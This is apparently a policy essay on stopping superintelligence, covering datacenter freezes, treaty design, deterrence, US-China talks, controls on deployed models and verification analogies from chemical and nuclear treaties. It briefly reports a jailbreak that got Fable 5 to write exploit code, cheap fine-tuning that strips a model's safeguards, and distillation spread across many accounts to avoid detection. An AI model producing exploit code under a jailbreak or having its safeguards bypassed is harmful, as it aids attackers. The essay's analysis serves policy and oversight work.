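Leahy and Alfour argue that a simple ban on new American datacenters wouldn't stop companies from pursuing superintelligence, because datacenters are only a means to that end. They say companies would instead spend their money on better algorithms, run larger projects in the datacenters they already have, or build abroad. The Sanders bill also covers upgrades and exports, so each of these routes needs checking against it.

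Leahy and Alfour cite Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, to show how much algorithms can achieve. He estimates that OpenAI may have spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, and that an equivalent now costs about $73 to train. The cost has therefore fallen nearly 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. But some of the fall comes from cheaper computation rather than better algorithms, and a freeze might slow the decline in computation prices. Reproducing a small, old model is also easier than building one that is better than any before it.

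A simple model shows what the freeze could still achieve. Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor of c each year, and that better algorithms make each operation a times as useful. The time needed for a total gain of G is then

years = log G / log(c × a).

With c = 4 and a = 3, roughly the past rates, a thousandfold gain takes 2.8 years. If the freeze stopped all growth in compute (c = 1) and a stayed at 3, the same gain would take 6.3 years. If companies spent their construction money on research instead and raised a to 5, it would take 4.3 years. They would have to raise a to 12 to cancel the freeze's effect.

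The freeze would delay companies less if they could move chips from other work to training. Their largest training runs use only some of their chips, and the rest serve customers or run experiments. Suppose a company could devote ten times as much compute to one run by neglecting everything else. The thousandfold gain would then take 4.2 years with a = 3 and 2.9 years with a = 5. In the second case, the freeze would delay the company by about a month.

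These numbers aren't forecasts, but they suggest that Leahy and Alfour are right that a freeze can't prevent superintelligence and too quick to dismiss the delay it would cause. A fixed supply of compute might also slow research on algorithms, and it would make training more expensive, because a company would have to turn away customers to free up chips. But the delay could end abruptly. If Congress lifted the freeze after three years, companies would combine new datacenters with three years of improvements in algorithms, and regulators might face a larger jump than any they had seen.

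The export ban in the Sanders bill would partly prevent American companies from avoiding the freeze by building abroad. Leahy and Alfour suggest that these companies could build in the United Arab Emirates or China, but the bill would bar them from shipping American chips to new datacenters in either country unless that country had comparable laws. They could still rent existing datacenters abroad or use Chinese chips. Foreign governments that suddenly lost access to NVIDIA's products would also have a strong reason to fund a competitor.

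State freezes have no such protection. Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, told Higgins for *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* that datacenters would move to states with more favorable rules. If enough states refused them, American companies could build overseas. The chip rule that Washington introduced in November would not stop them, because it exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

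A freeze may help some of the companies it is meant to restrain. National Law Review reports early signs that operating datacenters are becoming more valuable as new ones become harder to build. The largest AI companies own or have reserved much of the existing capacity, and they could outbid a university for what is left.

### The argument against acting alone

Leahy and Alfour's other objection is that a freeze would be "unilateral disarmament". They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because an uncontrollable system threatens its builder's own government as much as anyone else. But a country that gives up datacenters on its own loses military and economic power, and has to trust its rivals to follow.

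An example with two equally powerful states shows the difference. Any superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of destroying both states, a loss of 100 for each. Its builder gains nothing even if they survive, because nobody can control it. If one state builds a superintelligence, each state's expected loss is 50. If both do, the chance that at least one system is destructive rises to 75 percent, and each state's expected loss rises to 75.

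Suppose that a state gains 10 from its own new datacenters. If its rival has none, the state gains another 5 and the rival loses 5. But each state's datacenters also bring superintelligence closer, which reduces each state's payoff by 8. The table shows the payoffs for one of the states.

| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence | 0 | −50 |
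| Build superintelligence | −50 | −75 |
| Freeze datacenters | 0 | −13 |
| Build datacenters | 7 | −6 |

Whatever its rival does, the state is better off banning superintelligence, and also better off building datacenters. But if both states build datacenters, each gets −6, whereas each would get 0 if they agreed to stop. This is a prisoner's dilemma. These payoffs support ControlAI's policies of banning superintelligence unilaterally if necessary but restricting datacenters only jointly.

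The case for a unilateral ban on superintelligence assumes that superintelligence is useless to its builder. Suppose instead that the builder has an even chance of keeping control, that control is worth V, and that disaster is worth −100. Building alone is then worth 0.5V − 50, which is positive if V is greater than 100. If the chance of disaster is only 10 percent, the value is 0.9V − 10, and a V of 12 is enough to make building look attractive. A government that believes this will want to win the race, and its self-interest will be enough to explain why it refuses a ban.

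Leahy and Alfour also write that China would have no reason to stop if the United States froze construction. For datacenters, this follows from the table. For superintelligence, it is hard to reconcile with their premise, since an uncontrollable system would threaten China as much as the United States. If both governments accepted the premise, each would ban superintelligence without a treaty. Neither has done so, which suggests that they don't accept it or don't yet take the prospect seriously.

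The case against a unilateral freeze depends on how large the risk is. In the example, a state gains 15 from building, 10 from income and 5 from the advantage, and loses 8 from the danger its own datacenters create. A state that put that danger above 15 would freeze construction alone. If the higher bills and pollution behind local complaints reduced the benefit of datacenters from 10 to 2, the state would gain only 7 from building and still lose 8. A freeze would then be worthwhile even if the rival kept building.

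In practice, a ban on superintelligence is hard to separate from restrictions on its precursors. A ban that covers only finished superintelligence may come too late, so a country acting alone must either accept weak enforcement or restrict precursors in some way. ControlAI's own British bill restricts them. The group could reply that registering chips or licensing the largest training runs is far less burdensome than stopping all construction. That seems right, but the objection is then to the severity of the Sanders bill, and a milder American law on precursors might be acceptable on the same grounds.

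### The case for moving first

The table assumes the states are equal, but the United States is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States maintains an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If American companies are the most likely to build the first superintelligence, American datacenters account for more of the danger than Chinese ones, and stopping them would reduce the risk more than the table implies.

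MIRI's researchers nevertheless expect little from a pause by the United States alone, which they estimate would gain about six months. That estimate holds if China is about six months behind the United States and Chinese companies keep progressing at the same speed. But their progress might slow during a pause. Leahy and Alfour themselves say that China has used public access to American models to distill nearly equivalent ones, and Chinese companies couldn't copy American models that were never built. The United States would also lose its lead, and Chinese companies might then develop the most dangerous systems beyond the reach of American law.

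The estimate applies to a pause in AI development, which is a stronger measure than a construction freeze. Under the Sanders bill, American companies would keep training models with the chips they have, so they would lose their lead more slowly than under a pause, but the world would also gain less time.

Restraint by one side has sometimes led to restraint by the other. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced, without waiting for a treaty, that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures about a week later, also without a treaty. President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 helped lead to a treaty banning them in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly violated it on an enormous scale.

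In both cases the United States gave up weapons it could easily do without, since it still had thousands of other nuclear weapons. Datacenters are more valuable than those weapons were. A better analogy would be a country giving up something it badly wanted, but good examples are hard to find.

Supporters of the Sanders bill can also argue that its export clause gives other countries a reason beyond goodwill to follow America's example, because they could get American chips only by passing comparable laws. This might persuade a country such as Malaysia, which wants datacenters and doesn't make its own advanced chips. It would be much less likely to persuade China, which already faces American chip controls and is building its own industry. Foreign governments would also have more reason to cooperate if the bill required only safety laws, rather than American labor and climate policies as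 well.

### Agreements that wait for enough members

ControlAI instead proposes a conditional agreement. Countries agree to restrict precursors, but the restrictions take effect only once a critical mass has joined, so no country has to take what Leahy and Alfour call a "leap of faith". In the example, a state loses almost nothing by signing, because it stays at −6 while its rival holds out and both move to 0 once the rival joins. A unilateral freeze risks −13.

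Many treaties already work like this, and their entry conditions can determine whether and when they take effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could enter into force only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialized countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States withdrew, the protocol could not reach 55 percent without Russia, which gained considerable bargaining power and ratified only in 2004. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which requires ratification by 44 named countries, is still not in force.

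An agreement on AI chips could take effect once its members hold a set share of the world's computing power, rather than once a set number of countries have signed. If the threshold were 90 percent of the world's AI chips, the agreement could not bind the United States or China without the other, as long as each had more than a tenth of the total. A threshold based on the number of signatories would be easier to meet but could bind dozens of countries with hardly any chips. MIRI's agreement avoids this problem by making the United States and China founding members, though it cannot take effect unless both agree.

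The main weakness is that companies can keep training larger models while negotiators look for the last few members, and a company might build the system that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Leahy and Alfour would have countries ban superintelligence in the meantime. Whether that is enough depends on how well each country can enforce the ban without restricting precursors.

States would still be tempted to cheat after a conditional agreement takes effect. In the example, a state that secretly resumes building while its rival complies gets 7 instead of 0. Leahy and Alfour therefore want mutual inspections and escalating penalties, including sanctions against countries that automate too much of their economy or let general-purpose AI into military command systems. Those two triggers look hard to agree on because every industrial country automates and armies rarely let foreigners inspect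 their command systems.

AI executives have also made conditional offers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would too. A month later Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The Sanders bill quotes both men in support of a moratorium, but neither endorsed a pause by the United States alone. Their statements fit ControlAI's position better. They are also easy to make, since they require nothing of either company until somebody else arranges the agreement.

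### Deterrence instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way for states to restrain rivals without their consent. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to use AI to dominate others would expect them to sabotage the project. Rivals might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could target the datacenter or its power supply, first with cyberattacks and eventually with missiles.

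Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think great powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are easy to disrupt and no government would accept a rival becoming invincible. They want governments to make the threat more stable by explaining which projects would provoke an attack and building datacenters far from cities. Inspections could reassure a rival that a project was harmless.

Deterrence would be most useful against a government that rejects ControlAI's premise and thinks it could control a superintelligence. Such a government has little to gain from a ban, but it may still hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a datacenter that a rival will destroy. A country that had banned superintelligence could use the same threat to stop others from exploiting its restraint. Leahy and Alfour come close to this argument when they write that countries have a "legitimate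 right to self-defense" against states that pursue superintelligence.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A government can usually tell when nuclear missiles have hit its cities, and it threatens to retaliate only after they do. To stop a rival from building superintelligence, it must act before the rival succeeds, using uncertain intelligence about a training run. The datacenter may also be running hospital software, so the government would have to judge how much of the computing was dangerous. It might wait until it is too late to stop the rival, or attack too early and start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

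Sabotage also becomes less effective as the compute needed falls, because small clusters are hard to find. A developer can keep copies of the model's weights in several places. An attack on a datacenter might therefore delay a determined state by months without ending its project. Both sides would know this, which could encourage the weaker one to hide its chips and the stronger one to strike sooner.

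### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Despite the name, the governments have not agreed to prevent superintelligence in the usual sense. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, and that the Chinese foreign ministry calls the same arrangement the China-US AI Dialogue.

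They did agree to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They still disagreed over AI chips. They expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported.

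Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree to. If they are right, a conditional agreement on datacenters would not take effect for years, because any sensible condition for its entry into force would require both countries to join.

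The incident channel is a more modest test of whether the two governments can share information about AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country would be one likely trigger. Each government could introduce its domestic reporting rule without closing a datacenter or waiting for the other to sign an agreement.

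## When a deployed model is itself a precursor

A ceiling on new training runs or a freeze on datacenter construction doesn't affect a model that is already deployed. Its developer can still improve it, customers can copy some of its abilities into their own models, and researchers can use it to look for better training methods. A law that ignores deployed models therefore leaves open several ways to build a stronger one.

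### From one model to the next

Further training is the easiest route for an inspector to notice. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual formula another 10²³ FLOP would let its developer train it on

10²³ / (6 × 37 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

That is about 3 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens in its original training. The gain in ability could be much larger than 3 percent, because developers aim post-training at the skills they care about most. An inspector can estimate the compute the same way as for a new model. A compute limit also separates such training fairly well from ordinary customization. For example, a hospital that trained the same model on a billion tokens of medical notes would use about 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 450 times less.

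Distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights, only an account to collect its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often warned of foreign laboratories, such as DeepSeek, extracting its models' capabilities in this way. The provider could search its records for signs of distillation, but a careful copier can hide them. Suppose a company collects 10 billion tokens through 1,000 accounts over 100 days. Each account receives 100,000 tokens a day, which a programmer who relies on AI agents might also use. An inspector might do better to examine the student model. Under Article IV of MIRI's agreement, a developer would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and it would have to explain where 10 billion tokens of another model's answers came from.

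A developer can also spend more computation on running a model and keep the results. Suppose a model solves a difficult programming problem once in a thousand attempts. If software can check the solutions, the developer can save the successful attempts at many such problems and train the next version on them. That version may solve such problems at the first attempt, and the developer can start again with harder ones. Until the training step, this looks like heavy ordinary use. A rule could require datacenters to report how much computation each customer buys, but a regulator could not tell from the amount alone whether a customer was doing this or, for example, screening molecules for a drug company.

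A model that does AI research leaves the fewest traces. Its weights don't change, and its outputs don't have to go into any training data. If it suggests a method that halves the compute a developer needs, the next training run will look smaller to an inspector. A rule could instead require companies to report how much of their research code models write, how much compute AI agents use for experiments, and which decisions people still make. Only the company has those records, so the rule would also have to give auditors access to them.

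### What MIRI's agreement would allow

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using the models that exist when the agreement takes effect, but would count any further training of them as post-training. They would cap that training at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling for new models, presumably because many existing models already exceed that ceiling and would start from a higher level.

The agreement would not try to recall open weights. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using files that are already public, but can stop them from modifying the models heavily, since that takes many chips. Small modifications would remain legal, including some harmful ones. For example, someone can train a published model to drop its safeguards with far less than 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins.

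The post-training limit also has a gap. It applies to each run, and neither Article II nor Article IV specifies whether successive runs on the same model are added together. A developer planning ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would need approval for each one, so inspectors could notice and refuse. But a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would reach the same total without needing any approval. One more sentence could make the limit cumulative, but inspectors would then need a training history for every model. That is feasible for a company's private model but much harder for a published one that thousands of people have copied and altered.

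All of this assumes that people can safely run existing models. Scher and colleagues want to stop development early, partly because rules on training would not be enough once a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research through inference alone.

A model of DeepSeek-V3's size that could do AI research as well as a professional would need about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to write a token. Sixteen H100s running at a tenth of their top speed could write about 21,000 tokens a second, enough for more than 400 copies at 50 tokens a second each. With 8-bit weights, the model would take up about 671 of the cluster's 1,280 gigabytes of memory. MIRI's agreement doesn't require anyone to register 16 chips, so someone could run the equivalent of a large research department in a single room without any inspector knowing. The copies would have no chips left for experiments, which would slow them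 down a lot, but they could still analyze published results and write code for someone else to test.

Such a model would also weaken the agreement's restrictions on research, which depend on inspectors tracking the relatively few people with the necessary skills. If a model had those skills, people without them could direct the research, and inspectors would have no list of those people.

### Can models already do AI research?

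Scher and colleagues did not expect models below their training ceiling to be dangerous, given the algorithms of mid-2025. They also left the larger existing models in use, accepting that people could run them without much risk. They said it was unclear how far away automated AI research was, and cited independent experts whose median dates for it ranged from 2028 to 2033.

Evidence from 2026 makes it harder to be so relaxed about existing models, although most of it comes from companies that sell them. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based this claim on its own measurements. By March 2028 it wants an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could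 set its own research questions and conduct experiments with less human supervision.

An intern in this sense still needs a lot of help. OpenAI found that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Most of the agents' work was coding, running evaluations, fixing research infrastructure and monitoring experiments, with little high-level planning. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the researchers also had much more compute, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the agents.

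Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads." In September it put that share at 26 percent for August, up from less than 1 percent in February, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, so outsiders can't easily check the figure.

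Even an accurate share would not say how much faster research is going. Suppose that Claude took over a share s of the work and finished it instantly, while people did the rest at their old pace. Research would then speed up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

With s = 0.26, the formula gives about 1.35. To double the pace, Claude would have to finish half the work instantly. The true figure could be higher, because the formula leaves out the help that models give with tasks people still lead, or lower, because it leaves out the time people spend checking Claude's work.

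Models also tend to master the easier tasks first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is much easier than thinking of an experiment worth running.

A feedback loop would matter more than any single speedup. Suppose people working without AI need 12 months to develop each new generation of models. If the current generation makes them 1.5 times as fast, the next will arrive after 8 months. If that one makes them 2.2 times as fast and its successor 4 times, the next two will take about 5.5 and 3 months. But if the speedups grow only from 1.5 to 1.6 and then 1.65, each generation will still take more than 7 months. Both sequences start with the same model,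 so measuring how much today's models help isn't enough to tell which one has begun.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before automating all of it. METR also notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic used. The review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not the Mythos models that followed.

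Governments mostly see what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the evidence depends almost entirely on companies' "patchy, voluntary releases" and that existing benchmarks are not enough to measure or forecast automated research. A law could improve the evidence without restricting anybody by requiring companies to report the same indicators every quarter and letting an auditor check how they calculated them.

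On this evidence, existing models don't yet fit the example of a research department in one room, because people still choose the questions and rescue many of the longer tasks. But treaty drafters can no longer safely assume that deployed models do little for AI research. Limits on training might have been enough for an agreement signed in 2025, but one signed now would probably also need rules on how people use the strongest existing models, at least inside the companies that build them.

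### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already treated deployed models as controlled goods, though for a different reason. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public version, Fable 5, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests. The other, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

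Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied in the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

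CNN learned that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) claims that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, removing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could have used Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order to Anthropic didn't cover. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has said much less about its own reasoning.

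The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters about semiconductor exports to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. It was also the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The administration opposes mandatory licensing of models before their release, but it imposed a licence requirement on one three days after its release.

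The legal basis was weak. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. But its letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither establishes that using a model over the internet is an export.

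Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving that person a model's weights would probably count as a release. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, and the Commerce Department has said in the past that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

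The government's best reply relies on distillation. If users can rebuild much of a model from its answers, then providing those answers may amount to handing over the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with software. A skilled programmer can reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, but the rules explicitly exclude that version from the kind of release that counts as an export within the United States. The comparison is fair as a reading of the current rules, but whether Congress should change them depends on how much of a model's ability distillation can recover.

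The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, a week after a lawsuit challenged them, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. In the meantime the company had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users were still affected after the controls ended.

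Gold reported that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. This was a request, not an order, and OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

The government has since given up its one standing control on models, the unenforced 2025 control on unpublished weights. The November 2026 chip rule formally removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule can still affect models indirectly. Holland & Knight report that exporters may need a licence to supply a datacenter if its customer, wherever it is based, uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one.

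The Fable case shows that a government can withdraw a model worldwide in one evening if a single company runs it on its own servers. No order could have withdrawn a model with open weights. But the June order restricted the wrong people if the goal was to prevent superintelligence. It took Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic, and most of them had no connection with AI research. Meanwhile, the company's American researchers could legally have spent those 18 days using Mythos 5 to help design its successor.

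### What to restrict, and who would lose

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that policymakers are moving from rules on weights, code and hardware toward rules on who may use a model and for what. A superintelligence law could apply either kind of rule to a finished model, and each would burden different people.

| Restriction | What it would hinder | Who would bear most of the cost |
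|---|---|---|
| No publication of new weights | Post-training and unmonitored use by outsiders | Universities, small companies, and hospitals that can't send data elsewhere |
| Less public access | Distillation and misuse by customers | Everyone who uses the model |
| No use for AI research by outsiders | Better methods found by customers | Students, academics and rival developers |
| Limits on use inside the developer | Automated research by the company closest to superintelligence | The developer, including its safety researchers |

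Restricting the publication of weights has the best claim to come first, because publication is the one step here that a government can't reverse. If it wrongly blocks a release, it can allow the release a year later, but no later law can recall weights that are already public. But a ban by one country would accomplish less than it seems to, since users could switch to weights published by Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. It would also deprive hospitals and laboratories of one of the few ways to use a strong model without sending private records to someone else's datacenter.

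Cutting off public access to a model is the most expensive choice and probably does the least to prevent superintelligence. It might make sense when a model greatly increases the danger of cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a scale for jailbreaks. It would measure how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. A regulator could use such a scale to decide when to withdraw a model, but none of the four criteria measures how much a model helps its users build a stronger one.

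A government worried mainly about distillation could choose a narrower rule, such as limiting how much text unidentified customers can obtain. Providers would have to verify customers' identities and keep records of their queries. Anthropic already stores Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and says this has real downsides with customers. The same records might reveal distillation, but a hospital or law firm could reasonably prefer a provider that keeps none.

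Limits on internal use are better targeted. Suppose a law let Anthropic use its strongest model for anything except research on making general-purpose AI more capable. A biologist who uses Claude to write code would notice no difference at first, though later models would improve more slowly. The exception would be hard to enforce because the same agent might edit code for both a payment page and a training program. Auditors could check which code the agents can change and how much compute they can use for experiments, but they would have to work inside the company. The law would also have to apply before a model is released, unlike the deployment ban in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

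Such a limit might also slow safety research. Fortune notes that some people hope self-improving AI systems could produce a breakthrough in AI safety. Scher and colleagues concede that automating this research might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and better ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. An exemption for safety research would leave a large loophole, because work on making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful. A sensible compromise might be to exempt particular projects that an outside reviewer has approved, though the reviews would cause some delay.

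ControlAI's position on this is less settled than its slogan suggests. Leahy and Alfour count existing AI systems among the precursors that no country should give up alone. Yet in the same essay they attack American companies for publishing their software and giving the public, including adversaries, access to their most advanced systems. They compare this with letting Lockheed Martin give away its F-35 fighter jets. Restricting such access would be a unilateral rule on a precursor. The two positions are compatible if the objection is to rules that weaken the country imposing them. A country that freezes its own datacenters weakens itself, while one that keeps its best models from rivals may preserve its lead. The Fable order shows how easily a rule meant to keep models from rivals can weaken the country that imposes it, since Americans lost access to the models too.

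### The case for leaving existing models alone

Someone could accept a ban on superintelligence and still oppose restrictions on models already in use. People have used these models for months or years without a catastrophe, which is better evidence of safety than anyone has for a model that doesn't exist yet. Millions of people depend on them, and taking them away would turn many of those people against the ban too. For open weights, a restriction on ordinary use would be nearly unenforceable and would mostly burden people who obey the law.

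This argument is strong for use by the public, and MIRI's researchers largely accept it, but it is weaker for use inside AI companies. A safe record with customers who want help with spreadsheets is weak evidence of what happens when a company sets thousands of copies to work on their own successor. The record also covers models as they are now, so it doesn't justify unlimited post-training. A government could let people keep using existing models freely while capping further training and auditing the largest developers' research.

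An agreement that protects existing models would still have to decide which models count as existing. If it protected every model trained before it took effect, companies would have a strong reason to train the largest models they could during the negotiations. Those models would stay in use while the agreement lasted, and would probably be more capable than anything a newcomer could legally build. The agreement could avoid this by protecting only models trained before the negotiations began. Governments often similarly apply tax changes from the day they announce them, so that nobody can rush to avoid them.

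## Telling permitted from prohibited uses of the same resource

If people may keep using existing models but may not train much larger ones, the same chips can be used for either, and someone has to find out how they are being used. Chemists and nuclear engineers have worked under similar rules for decades. Two treaties let them keep materials that could go into weapons, as long as they use them for something else.

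### How treaties control chemicals and uranium

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few uses outside weapons, such as sarin, but it also includes a nitrogen mustard that doctors have used against cancer. A country may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total, and it must declare any laboratory that makes more than 100 grams a year. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which can be turned into mustard gas in one step but is also used in inks and dyes. Countries must declare plants that handle more than a tonne of it a year. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The declaration threshold for these is 30 tonnes a year.

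The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals mostly determine who has to report and accept inspections, but the ban itself depends on purpose. The convention counts any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research and medicine.

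A ban based on purpose is hard to evade by switching to a substance that isn't listed. Chlorine isn't on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, because waterworks and factories need so much of it, but Syria still violated the convention when its air force dropped chlorine on Douma in 2018. Countries added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only after a 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

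The words about types and quantities let inspectors test a claim of permitted use without having to establish anyone's intent. Two tonnes of thiodiglycol at an ink factory is unremarkable, but an operator with 500 tonnes and no customers for that much ink would need to explain the stock.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 relies more on amounts. Countries without nuclear weapons may run reactors and even enrich uranium, but they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of the material goes into bombs. The agency plans its inspections around "significant quantities", the approximate amounts that might be enough to make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

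IAEA inspectors work much like accountants. For each facility they calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency take measurements to check the operator's figures, and use cameras and seals to make sure nothing moves between visits. The agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

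Both treaties therefore ask which item someone has, how much of it, and for what purpose. MIRI's agreement asks the same questions about AI.

| Test | Chemicals | Nuclear material | AI under MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which item? | Three schedules, plus any toxic chemical meant as a weapon | Plutonium, uranium and thorium | AI chips and training runs |
| How much? | Declaration thresholds from 100 grams to 30 tonnes a year | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | More than 16 H100-equivalents; 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP |
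| For what purpose? | Industry, research and medicine, but not weapons | Energy, research and medicine, but not bombs | Running existing models, but not large-scale training |

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a precedent for a plain numerical cap. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons, which made it harder to develop the largest warheads. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty in support of their ceiling on training. But the size of a test was hard to measure. American analysts estimated it from seismic waves, which travelled better through the rock at the main Soviet site than through the rock in Nevada, so some Soviet tests looked bigger than they were. Washington accused Moscow of cheating. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after each side had measured an explosion at the other's test site.

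### Where chips and models differ

Laboratory tests can distinguish fuel for power stations, which is usually 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, from weapons material, which is around 90 percent. In 2023, IAEA inspectors found particles of 83.7 percent at an Iranian plant that had declared enrichment up to 60 percent. A chip, by contrast, looks the same after training a banned model as after answering patients' questions. Inspectors therefore have to monitor chips while they are running, or rely on records that someone could falsify.

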